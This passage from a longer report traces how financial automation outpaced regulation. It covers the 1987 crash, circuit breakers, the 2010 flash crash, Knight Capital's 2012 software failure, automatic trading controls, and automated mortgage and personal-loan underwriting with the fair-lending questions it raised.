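| Binding rule for exchanges' computers | 10% of volume in NYSE-listed shares, about 1993 | Regulation SCI, compliance from November 2015 | About 22 years, with voluntary reviews throughout |
| EU rules for algorithmic trading | 24–43% of share trading, 2013 | MiFID II, January 2018 | At least 4 years |
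| US rule for automated futures trading | Over 70% of futures trading, 2015 | CFTC principles, January 2021 | At least 5 years |
| Registration of direct-access futures traders | About 35% of futures trading, 2015 | Nothing yet | 11 years so far |
| Linked records of share and option orders | 10% of volume in NYSE-listed shares, about 1993 | Consolidated audit trail, July 2024 | About 31 years |
| One record covering shares and futures | Both markets largely electronic by 2009 | Nothing yet | 17 years so far |

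## Three market failures and the automatic controls that followed

Late rules and missing records do little harm until trading goes wrong, as it did in October 1987, May 2010 and August 2012. Supervisors had no rule suited to the practices behind the first two failures. A suitable rule had been in force for a year before the third, but the firm at the centre of that failure had not complied with it.

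### October 1987: selling by formula

Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds and other large investors to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares at each level of the market, with less in shares as prices fell and more as they rose. The firms that ran the models usually sold share-index futures instead of the shares themselves, because futures were cheaper to trade. According to Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007), they ran the models periodically and traded in batches. People still placed the orders, but the model determined how much to sell.

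The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, estimated the assets managed this way at $60–90 billion, after they had more than quadrupled during 1987. A typical model required selling over 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%. By the evening of Friday 16 October, bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers had helped push the market down about 10%. The models therefore implied at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

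Other traders could work out what the insurers still had to sell, and some sold first. On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding floor traders' own dealing. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of actual shares. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of futures and the underlying shares, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to New York. The specialists there had at most $3 billion to buy with. The Dow Jones average fell 22.6% that day.

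A formula like this can feed on itself. If insurers manage $60 billion and sell 2% of it for every 1% the market falls, each 1% fall produces $1.2 billion of new sales. Let *i* be the percentage by which $1 billion of selling lowers prices, and let *k* be 1.2 × *i*. As long as *k* is below 1:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *i* is 0.5, an invented value, *k* is 0.6, and news that would have lowered prices by 4% lowers them by 10%. If *i* is 0.7, the same news lowers them by 25%. Small errors in estimating how much selling a market can absorb therefore matter a great deal, and the insurers had made a large one. The Task Force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", in which each fund assumed it could sell quickly because trading was easy on normal days, when the others were not trying to sell too.

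*Stock Market Crashes* (Boston Fed, 1993) described this "cascade theory" as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The CFTC (1988) disputed it, arguing that the theory relied on assumptions that might not match how firms actually traded, and that it described at most a brief adjustment caused by investors changing their minds about what shares were worth. The formula above does leave out buyers who step in when shares look cheap. London had also fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, although it was partly catching up after a storm closed the market there on Friday. The Task Force's detailed records of who sold are good evidence that the insurers made the fall worse, but they cannot show how far prices would have fallen without their selling.

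Carlson notes that a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". But portfolio insurance had quadrupled within a year, so regulators had only months to write a rule for it.

### Halting the whole market

The Task Force recommended circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. A pause gives firms time to settle their debts and check that their trading partners are solvent, and it lets buyers who don't trade by formula assess prices. The market had halted without circuit breakers in 1987, but haphazardly, as the New York exchange's order system clogged and some market makers stopped responding.

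The exchanges introduced the first market-wide halts in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12%, stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The market reached it on 27 October, paused for half an hour, then fell another 200 points within 25 minutes of reopening and closed for the day. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. The present thresholds date from April 2013:

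| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Effect on US share trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
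| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

Every exchange stopped and restarted trading as planned, unlike in 1987. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading, though the group included the exchanges that ran them. But on three of the four days the market closed below the level at which it had halted, so the pause did not end the decline. The decline never reached 13%, but the Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures that month, and we can't know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

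Critics worry that a threshold for halting trading attracts prices towards it, which economists call the magnet effect. Someone who has to sell today and sees the market down 6% has a reason to hurry before trading stops at 7%, and hurried selling makes the halt more likely. Carlson describes something similar on 19 October 1987. The SEC's chairman mentioned the possibility of a "very temporary" halt, and rumours that the exchange would close reportedly led traders to sell more for fear of being locked in. At a roundtable in June 2010, the finance professor Charles Jones said researchers had found it very difficult to detect a magnet effect, and that any effect was very minor (SEC, *Panel 1 Transcript*, 2010).

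Events in China in January 2016 gave the critics stronger evidence. The country's new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within twelve minutes of the opening and reached the 7% threshold about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the system that evening.

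The two Chinese thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to expect a second. The American thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart. Together, the two cases suggest that the magnet effect depends heavily on the distance between thresholds. The Chinese circuit breaker probably made two bad days worse, but it was not the main cause of the decline, since share prices kept falling for much of January after its suspension.

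### 6 May 2010: an order that followed volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, the main futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The seller was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010).

The firm used an execution algorithm with unusual settings. It targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to time or price", according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. In a similar-sized sale within the previous year, the firm had taken price and time into account. Unlike the VWAP program described earlier, the algorithm had no schedule for the day, so any increase in trading made it sell faster.

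The high-frequency traders who bought the contracts did not want to keep them and soon resold them, often to one another. In the most extreme example, from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, fast traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Because the program could sell 9% of trading volume, those trades alone would have allowed it to sell another 2,400 contracts, twelve times as many as the fast traders had absorbed.

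Meanwhile the real buyers were disappearing. The SEC's Gregg Berman described what investigators later found in the exchange's order book. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, gave these totals for all the waiting orders to buy:

| Time | Contracts that buyers were offering to take |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 15,000 |
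| About 2:44 p.m. | About 1,000 |

Anyone watching only the best prices would have missed this, because the number of orders close to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon. The futures contract fell 5% in about five minutes. At 2:45 the exchange's computer detected a severe imbalance and paused trading for five seconds. Prices started to recover when trading resumed. Jones credited the pause with ending the crash, but acknowledged that this was a single observation. The program kept selling until 2:51 and sold about half of its contracts during the recovery.

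A second crisis followed a few minutes later, in individual shares. The speed of the fall pushed market-making firms past the limits they had set on their losses and holdings. Many also suspected that their price data were wrong, which would have made trading unsafe, and they were reluctant to trade even if the data were right. Procter & Gamble, the household-goods company, was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Berman calculated that $25 million of buying at the first price would have been enough to meet the selling, but nobody provided it.

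Some shares traded for a cent. Market makers had to display a price at all times, so those who didn't want to trade had entered "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that they expected no one to accept them. When the real offers vanished, investors' market orders were filled at the stub quotes. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from pre-crash levels.

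Human market makers would not necessarily have stayed, because they, like automated ones, withdrew when they expected to lose money. At the same roundtable as Jones, Ian Domowitz of the brokerage ITG recalled 28 May 1962, when IBM fell by almost 5.5% in under 19 minutes and the specialists failed to stop it. Automation shortened the time available to respond and spread the trouble across many venues.

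### Nearly five months to explain it

The crash lasted about 20 minutes. The SEC and CFTC published a preliminary report 12 days later, but it did not explain what had happened. The full report followed on 1 October (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010, *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*), 148 days after the crash.

The delay came mostly from assembling the share-trading data. Because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, the CFTC assembled its data within a few weeks. Each share exchange used its own data formats, and an SEC team worked full-time for three months to build a single database. Even then, the team mostly analyzed trading minute by minute, although the firms it was studying traded in thousandths of a second. Over the same summer, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed traders for hours at a time, with up to four interviews a day.

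The Brady task force had identified this gap in January 1988. Regulators could already trace futures trades to customers, but stock exchanges had no system that recorded each trade's time and the customer behind it. The task force wanted every major exchange to have one. Twenty-two years later, the futures regulator could still reconstruct a crash much faster than the stock regulator, and Berman said a consolidated audit trail would have produced the explanation months earlier.

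Better data did not settle the argument over the cause. CME, the exchange's owner, objected to the focus on one seller in a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and under 9% of the volume while the program was running. But volume is a poor measure when fast traders are passing the same contracts around. The sale was more than one and a half times as large as all the buy orders waiting in the book in mid-afternoon.

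In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and co-authors used the futures exchange's records of who traded to conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three days before it. A large gap had opened between long-term sellers and long-term buyers, and other traders filled it only at much lower prices. Berman also rejected the view that fast traders had caused the crash, but found no support for the claim that they stabilise prices. In the share market, 17 such firms made up 40–50% of the value traded, and they moved from neutral trading to aggressive selling as the crash approached. These findings are compatible because a strategy that is harmless on one day can fail to help, or add to the selling, on the day of a crash.

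In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who had traded from a house in west London. His program, which the official report of 2010 had not mentioned, kept large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near, so they gave the impression of heavy selling but rarely traded. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The plea established that he had misled other traders, but not that this caused the crash, and he had switched the program off a few minutes before prices hit bottom. The program probably added to an existing imbalance.

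### Price bands for single shares

The market-wide halt did not trigger on 6 May, because the Dow fell by about 9% at worst and the first threshold was then 10%. Within weeks the exchanges and the SEC agreed to pilot trading halts for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes (Associated Press, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*). The SEC also banned stub quotes.

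The pilot's flaw was that it responded only after a trade had taken place at a bad price. In 2013 exchanges began replacing it with "limit up–limit down" bands, which prevent such trades. The middle of the band is the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% either side. If the average is $60.00, nobody can trade below $57.00 or above $63.00. When the lowest price any seller is asking reaches the lower limit, trading pauses for five minutes unless other traders buy or the seller withdraws within 15 seconds. Trading restarts with an auction. The bands are wider for smaller companies and near the close.

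Under these rules, Procter & Gamble's share price could not have gone from 23% down to 36% down in a minute. It could still have fallen 36% over an afternoon, because the average falls with the price and the band moves down with the average.

The main test came on 24 August 2015, when share prices dropped sharply at the opening and the bands caused almost 1,300 pauses, most of them in exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Market makers price a fund from its basket, so when some of the shares are paused, they can't be sure of the fund's correct price and avoid trading it. Berman had compared the firms' separate pauses in 2010 to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. The official pauses in 2015 also started at different moments, which recreated some of that problem. The bands did prevent trades at a cent, their main purpose,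 but Berman's judgement that they would treat "only the symptom" has held up well.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated the software that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

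The update was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician copied the new software to seven of eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The new software also reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

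Orders that reached the eighth server therefore activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. From 8:01 a.m. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

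In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second, and its shareholders lost 70% of their equity, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said the new single-share circuit breakers had helped to limit the impact, according to a summary of her statement in CMS's *SEC* (2012). The breakers halted trading in some of the affected shares, but they didn't stop Knight's program, and they didn't operate in the first 15 minutes of the day. In 37 shares, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

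### The rule that was already in force

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and its main requirements applied from July 2011. The rule requires every broker with a direct connection to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must reject orders that are too large, badly priced or apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. If a customer has used $49 million of a $50 million limit, the system must refuse its next order for $2 million, whatever the reason for it. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

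Knight checked customers' orders as they came in, but the faulty orders arose later, inside the software that sent orders out. Comparing the 212 orders entering that software with the millions leaving it would have exposed the error almost at once.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to any system that could stop an order. It relied on an employee watching a screen that did not display the limit. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at $2 million would have acted within a second. If Knight had lost the same percentage on that $2 million as it did on the full positions, it would have lost about $140,000.

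Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the rule in 2011 and concluded that the company met it. They had confirmed that the existing controls worked but had not asked what might happen if the order software failed. That October the company lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk used test data in live trading, and it fixed only the system involved. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, and nobody noticed that this was not what the rule required.

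The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. The fine came 14 months after the loss and was less than 3% of it, so it probably taught firms little that the loss hadn't already. The prospect of ruin had not made Knight careful beforehand. An examiner might have, because the rule also required a written description of the controls. Knight's description left out important trading desks until July 2012, and anyone who compared it with the company's business could have spotted the gap.

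Knight's failure suggests that this rule gave little protection until someone tested whether the required check could stop an order. It does not prove that such rules are useless, as is sometimes claimed, because cases where a broker's limit rejects a faulty order don't make the news, and no one counts them.

### Kill switches, and limits that need no explanation

A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Two weeks after Knight's loss, Australia's regulator proposed requiring one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC may take stock market tip from Australia* (2012). Flanagan's *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (2012) reported that exchanges in the United States and Europe began building their own after an SEC roundtable in October. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago recommended combining kill switches with limits on a firm's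 holdings, losses and rate of orders, according to Markets Media.

Someone has to decide when the switch operates. Knight's staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it traded. An automatic trigger avoids that delay but has to measure the right quantity. The shares Knight had bought were worth only $350 million more than those it had sold, about a twentieth of their combined value, so a switch that measured the difference could have been far too slow.

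Stopping a firm can also cause losses. If the switch operates after a market maker has bought shares but before it has sold futures against them, the firm is left exposed. If many firms stop in the same minute, buyers disappear, as they did in May 2010. Setting a lower limit therefore reduces the damage a firm can do before it is stopped, but causes more false alarms.

| Control | What it measures | Where it acts |
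|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | All share exchanges |
| Price band | Distance from the share's recent average price | Every venue trading the share |
| Pre-trade limit | Price and size of an order, and the firm's total exposure | The broker's gateway |
| Kill switch | A firm's exposure, losses or number of orders | The firm, its broker or the exchange |

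All four controls can work without anyone understanding the strategy behind an order. A broker's gateway would have blocked Knight's purchases whether they came from a forgotten function, a thief or a bad investment idea. The supervisor does not need the source code that the CFTC and trading firms disputed, and the limit still applies after a firm rewrites its program. These controls depend on a quantity that a computer can measure immediately and a point that every order must pass through.

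Automatic controls apply the same limits whatever the trader's motive, which is a weakness when the harm comes from orders that each look acceptable. Sarao's orders were at plausible prices, and neither a price band nor an exposure limit can distinguish a trader who wants to sell from one who intends to cancel the order. An investigator has to understand the strategy's purpose to tell them apart.

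## Automated underwriting: its spread and its supervision

Almost every decision a lending program makes looks ordinary by itself, as each of Sarao's orders did. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released their underwriting programs in 1995, and by 2000 more than half of the home loans they bought had passed through one. The law against credit discrimination was already two decades old in 1995, but regulators began collecting the records needed to test the programs properly only in 2018.

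### How a scorecard works

A credit scorecard assigns points to the facts in an application, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. Statisticians work out the points from old loans, because they know what each borrower's application looked like and whether the borrower later defaulted. In a common version, where *p* is the chance of default and *a* and *b* are constants:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × total points

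If *b* is 0.05, a value invented for illustration, 17 more points multiply the odds of default by about 2.3. That would raise a borrower's chance of default from 1% to about 2.3%.

*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) reprints a one-page scorecard that Freddie Mac gave to underwriters in the 1990s, and uses it to score three hypothetical loans. More points mean more risk, and Freddie Mac's cut-off was 15. The credit score in the second row is a FICO score, which summarises how reliably a person has repaid other debts.

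| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| Credit score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 50.5%: +30 | Under 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Months of payments in savings | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| **Total** | **14** | **17** | **15** |

Loans A and C pass, and Loan B fails. An underwriter who followed the usual guideline of the time, a debt-to-income ratio of at most 36%, would probably have preferred Loan B. Now a borrower could make up for a high ratio with a good credit score. Foote and colleagues take the worksheet as evidence that the ratio had become unimportant, which is a slightly odd reading, since the 30 points against Loan A are the largest number in the table.

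Several lenders had first tried to automate the underwriters' own reasoning. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, introduced a program in 1993 with rules based on watching expert underwriters at work. This approach was a dead end because it copied the experts' judgement without testing whether that judgement was good. Defaults are rare, so an underwriter sees too few of them to learn which combinations of strengths and weaknesses are dangerous.

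Freddie Mac tested underwriters' judgement almost by accident. It had bought about 1,000 loans from one large lender, and its quality checks suggested that many fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours. Underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000. Each method approved about half of the loans it covered, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. Foote and colleagues quote Straka, who described the test in 2000, as saying that the underwriters did little better "than flipping coins". The loans they had rejected performed about as well as those they had approved.

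Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, later ran the same loans through two versions of Freddie Mac's program:

| Who or what approved the loans | Share approved | Serious late payments among approved loans (average for all the loans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 52% | 1.04 |
| 1995 program | 45% | 0.21 |
| 2000 program | 87% | 0.70 |

Gates and colleagues worked for Freddie Mac, which was selling the program. The comparison also put the underwriters at a disadvantage, because another underwriter had already approved every loan in the sample and had presumably removed the obvious failures. Even so, the difference between 1.04 and 0.21 is too large to dismiss. The last row shows that Freddie Mac used its better predictions to approve almost twice as many of these loans in the 2000 version, accepting more than three times the rate of late payment among them.

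### What "accept" and "caution" meant

Freddie Mac's program was called Loan Prospector, and Fannie Mae's was called Desktop Underwriter. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and for most loans Loan Prospector returned "accept" or "caution". An "accept" meant Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. A "caution" sent the file to a human underwriter, who could still approve it. For loans with federal insurance or guarantees, the program returned "refer" instead of "caution", with much the same effect.

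The program could therefore approve a loan by itself but could not refuse one. In terms of the roles described earlier, the underwriter became an observer for the easy files and kept control of the difficult ones. This division was cautious about refusals, but it left nobody at Freddie Mac to recheck a bad approval.

Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start, whereas early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Fannie Mae adopted similar statistical rules in about 1997. This difference later let economists separate the effect of automation from the effect of new lending rules.

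Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, compared early users of Loan Prospector with similar lenders and found that the system shortened the time from application to closing by 3.6 days and the wait for a refusal by 11 days. The reduction in closing time is small partly because the underwriting decision is only one of many steps in buying a house.

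### From a tenth of loans to a majority

The two companies reported what share of the loans they bought had gone through their own programs:

| Year | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected these figures from the companies' annual reports. Freddie Mac gave the trade press a much higher figure for 1999, over 75%, and had expected usage to settle at 80–85%.

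If usage levelled off at 62%, Fannie Mae's figures for 1997 and 2000 imply that its program took 3.3 years to go from 10% to 90% of that level, and Freddie Mac's imply 4.7 years. Automating the matching of orders in NYSE-listed shares took about four and a half years at its fastest, so mortgage lending changed at a similar pace once it got going. Assuming a ceiling of 100% raises the estimates to about 5 and 9 years, but usage had clearly stopped climbing by 2002.

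The plateau understates how far automation had gone. From the late 1990s both companies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had underwritten with other programs, and the table excludes those loans. Among larger community banks, reported use of the two programs was around 85% in 2004. In 2023 about two-thirds of all new US mortgages went through one of them, including loans that neither company bought.

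Volume grew even faster than the share. Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in all of 1995 and was handling 40,000 applications a day by late 2003, according to Gates and colleagues. Much of the increase came from homeowners refinancing at lower interest rates.

### Why two buyers could move a whole industry

Most lenders already followed the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, even for loans they meant to keep. Once the two companies turned their guidelines into software, some of the rules existed only in the software. If a good borrower applied with a debt-to-income ratio of 45%, a lender using Loan Prospector might get an "accept" and a guaranteed buyer for the loan, while a competitor using only the printed guidelines would have to turn the borrower away or argue for an exception.

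The buyers could also change lenders' habits by sending them guidance. In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to the companies that sold it loans, advising a basic review for borrowers with FICO scores above 660 and great caution for those below 620. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within months.

Lenders still held back from using automated underwriting for two or three years. Loan Prospector cost about $400 per approval in late 1995, and it did not connect easily to lenders' other software. "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective," one early user told a trade magazine. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not accept each other's underwriting decisions, so a lender that wanted to compare them as buyers for its loans had to pay for both programs. When interest rates fell in 1998, refinancing applications rose sharply. Lenders had hired large numbers of underwriters in earlier booms, but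 this time many used the programs instead.

This history is almost the reverse of what happened at the New York Stock Exchange, where the members who stood to lose work from automation also governed the exchange. Loan underwriters did not control Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which expected to gain from automation. In both markets, though, a sudden rise in volume helped complete the move to automation, because people could not work fast enough to keep up.

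Dependence on two buyers can also keep old technology in use. News 12 reported that the buyers required a version of the FICO score built on data from the 1990s, long after newer versions were available. That version counted medical debts against people even after they had paid them, as Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021) noted.

### Small-business loans and Upstart

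Banks adopted scoring for small-business loans in the same years, though no dominant buyer was pushing them to. *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, by Akhavein, Frame and White, uses a January 1998 survey of just under 100 large American banking organisations. About three in five were scoring small-business loans, and the larger ones had generally started earlier. These figures count banks, so they do not measure how many loans banks decided by score.

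Upstart, a company founded in 2012, has automated more of the process than Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. It runs an online marketplace where banks and credit unions use its models to make personal loans, car loans and credit lines secured on homes. Its models consider education and employment history as well as the usual credit data. The company regularly reports what share of its loans are fully automated:

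| Date | Loans covered | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | All | More than two-thirds |
| Last quarter of 2023 | Small-dollar loans only | 80% |
| February 2026 | All | More than 90% |

The first figure comes from a statement published by NAACP LDF (2021), a civil rights organisation, the second from Upstart's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and the third from results published by Upstart (2026). The second figure covers only one product, so it can't be plotted on the same curve as the others. If the other two mean 67% and 90%, Upstart's pace implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about 12 years, much longer than the mortgage programs took. But Upstart was already two-thirds automated in 2019, so growth must have been much faster before then.

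Upstart counts a loan as automated if its own staff did not need to touch it, so work by a partner bank's staff might not register. For car loans and home credit lines, it considers only the steps up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the money is paid out. The automation share also excludes requests that didn't lead to a loan. Upstart made about 1.5 million loans in 2025, from 19.4% of the genuine requests it received, which implies about 7.7 million requests, of which the share excludes about 6.2 million.

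A shift toward smaller loans has probably helped too. Small loans are easier to automate because a mistake costs less. The number of loans rose 115% in 2025 but their total value rose only 86%, so the average loan shrank by about 13%, to roughly $7,300.

### An early law and late records

Congress passed the most important rule for supervising automated lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in 1974, long before supervisors needed to apply it to software. The Act banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin and age, and required lenders to give specific reasons to applicants they refused. These duties apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

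A scorecard makes reasons fairly easy to give. The lender of Loan B can find the 17 points in the column and tell the applicant that the problem was their credit history. More complex models are harder to explain. Suppose a model refuses people who have both changed jobs recently and taken out a large car loan, but approves people who have done only one of these. Two sound methods of explaining the refusal could give different reasons.

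In May 2022, a CFPB circular told lenders that such a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving applicants specific and accurate reasons, and that they may not use a model if they can't comply. A second circular, in September 2023, warned them against ticking the closest reason on a standard form when the real reason was different. Both circulars interpreted a law passed by Congress, so lenders would owe applicants reasons even if the circulars didn't exist.

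In 2000 the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, issued separate guidance on checking whether models worked. In 2011 the Comptroller and the Federal Reserve issued a fuller version, which asked banks to have each model, including models bought from others, tested by people who had not built it and to compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance covered banks but not Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or nonbank lenders. In October 2025 the Comptroller told community banks they did not need to validate their models every year.

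The CFPB tried closer supervision with Upstart, one of the few cases in which an American regulator followed a lending model continuously. Its staff stated in a letter that they had no present intention of recommending action against the company's model under the 1974 law (CFPB, 2017). In return, Upstart sent the bureau information about the model every quarter, according to Upstart (2020). The company received a new letter in 2020, but in 2022 it asked the bureau to end it so that it could change the model without waiting for a review.

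The worst delay was in collecting data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report on mortgage applications, and since 1990 the reports have included each applicant's race and income. But until 2018 they did not include the credit score, the debt-to-income ratio or the underwriting program's recommendation. A regulator could see from the reports that a lender refused Black applicants more often than white ones, but not whether their credit scores or debt-to-income ratios differed, or whether the program had recommended approval.

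| What supervisors needed | When they had it | Lag from 10% uptake, about 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on discrimination, and a duty to give reasons | 1974 and 1976 | None: about 20 years early |
| Guidance for banks on testing models | 2000, with a fuller version in 2011 | 3 years, or 14 for the fuller version |
| Records of applicants' finances and programs' recommendations | 2018 | About 21 years |

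### Did automation widen access fairly?

When the programs appeared, Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both companies for written assurances that the programs would be good for borrowers. Freddie Mac replied in 1996, promising, among other things, more accurate decisions and less room for prejudice.

Freddie Mac's best evidence on its lending to low- and moderate-income households comes from Gates and colleagues, who ran the applications that its underwriting program, Loan Prospector, received in 2002 through older versions of the program as well. The 1995 version would have accepted 51.8% of applicants from these households. The 2002 version accepted 83.4% of them, compared with 90.3% of applicants from better-off households. The increase shows that Freddie Mac became more willing to accept low- and moderate-income borrowers, but not whether this was because the program predicted risk better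 or because the company was willing to take more of it. The study also doesn't compare the program with human underwriters.

Upstart makes a similar case for its own model. In one test, the model approved people with FICO scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often as a conventional model did, and people under 25 about 32% more often. These are the company's own figures, and they show wider access to credit but don't show that applicants were treated equally.

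Other applicants gained little from automated underwriting. *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* (Passmore and Sparks, 1997) argued that automation would make low-risk borrowers cheaper to identify and process but might do much less for high-risk ones. *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the blog Credit Slips, pointed out that the programs ignored rent and utility payments and could not assess people with little or no credit history, many of whom were poor or belonged to minorities.

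In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation, made the best-known accusation of racial bias. Using public data on mortgage applications, it found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. David Stevens, a former head of the mortgage bankers' association, told its reporters that the underwriting programs "by intent may not discriminate but by effect likely do", according to Inman. The public data do not include credit scores, however, so lenders could see differences between some applicants whom The Markup treated as similar.

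*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used the confidential version of the data, which includes credit scores and the underwriting programs' recommendations. In 2018 and 2019 lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Differences in recorded risk explained all but 1–2 percentage points of the gap, and some of that remainder reflected risks the researchers could not observe directly. The results suggest that lenders seldom treated similar applicants differently, and they are much better evidence on that question than The Markup's.

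This evidence does not settle whether the outcome was fair. The programs do not use race, yet they recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who tend to have lower credit scores and smaller down payments. People who think fairness means treating equal files equally can be fairly satisfied with the programs, but better prediction will not answer the objection that past discrimination helped to produce those files. The Philadelphia Fed's *Discrimination in Mortgage Markets* (2022) concluded that automation seems to reduce discrimination without eliminating it, which fits the evidence on equal treatment.

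American law has long recognised both ideas. Under the "effects test", a lender can break the law without meaning to if its criteria exclude one group disproportionately and a less harmful alternative would serve the business as well. Since programs apply their criteria without regard to race, this test is the main legal check on them. In April 2025 an executive order made the test a low priority for federal agencies, and in November the CFPB proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the 1974 law.

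### Did it help to cause the housing boom?

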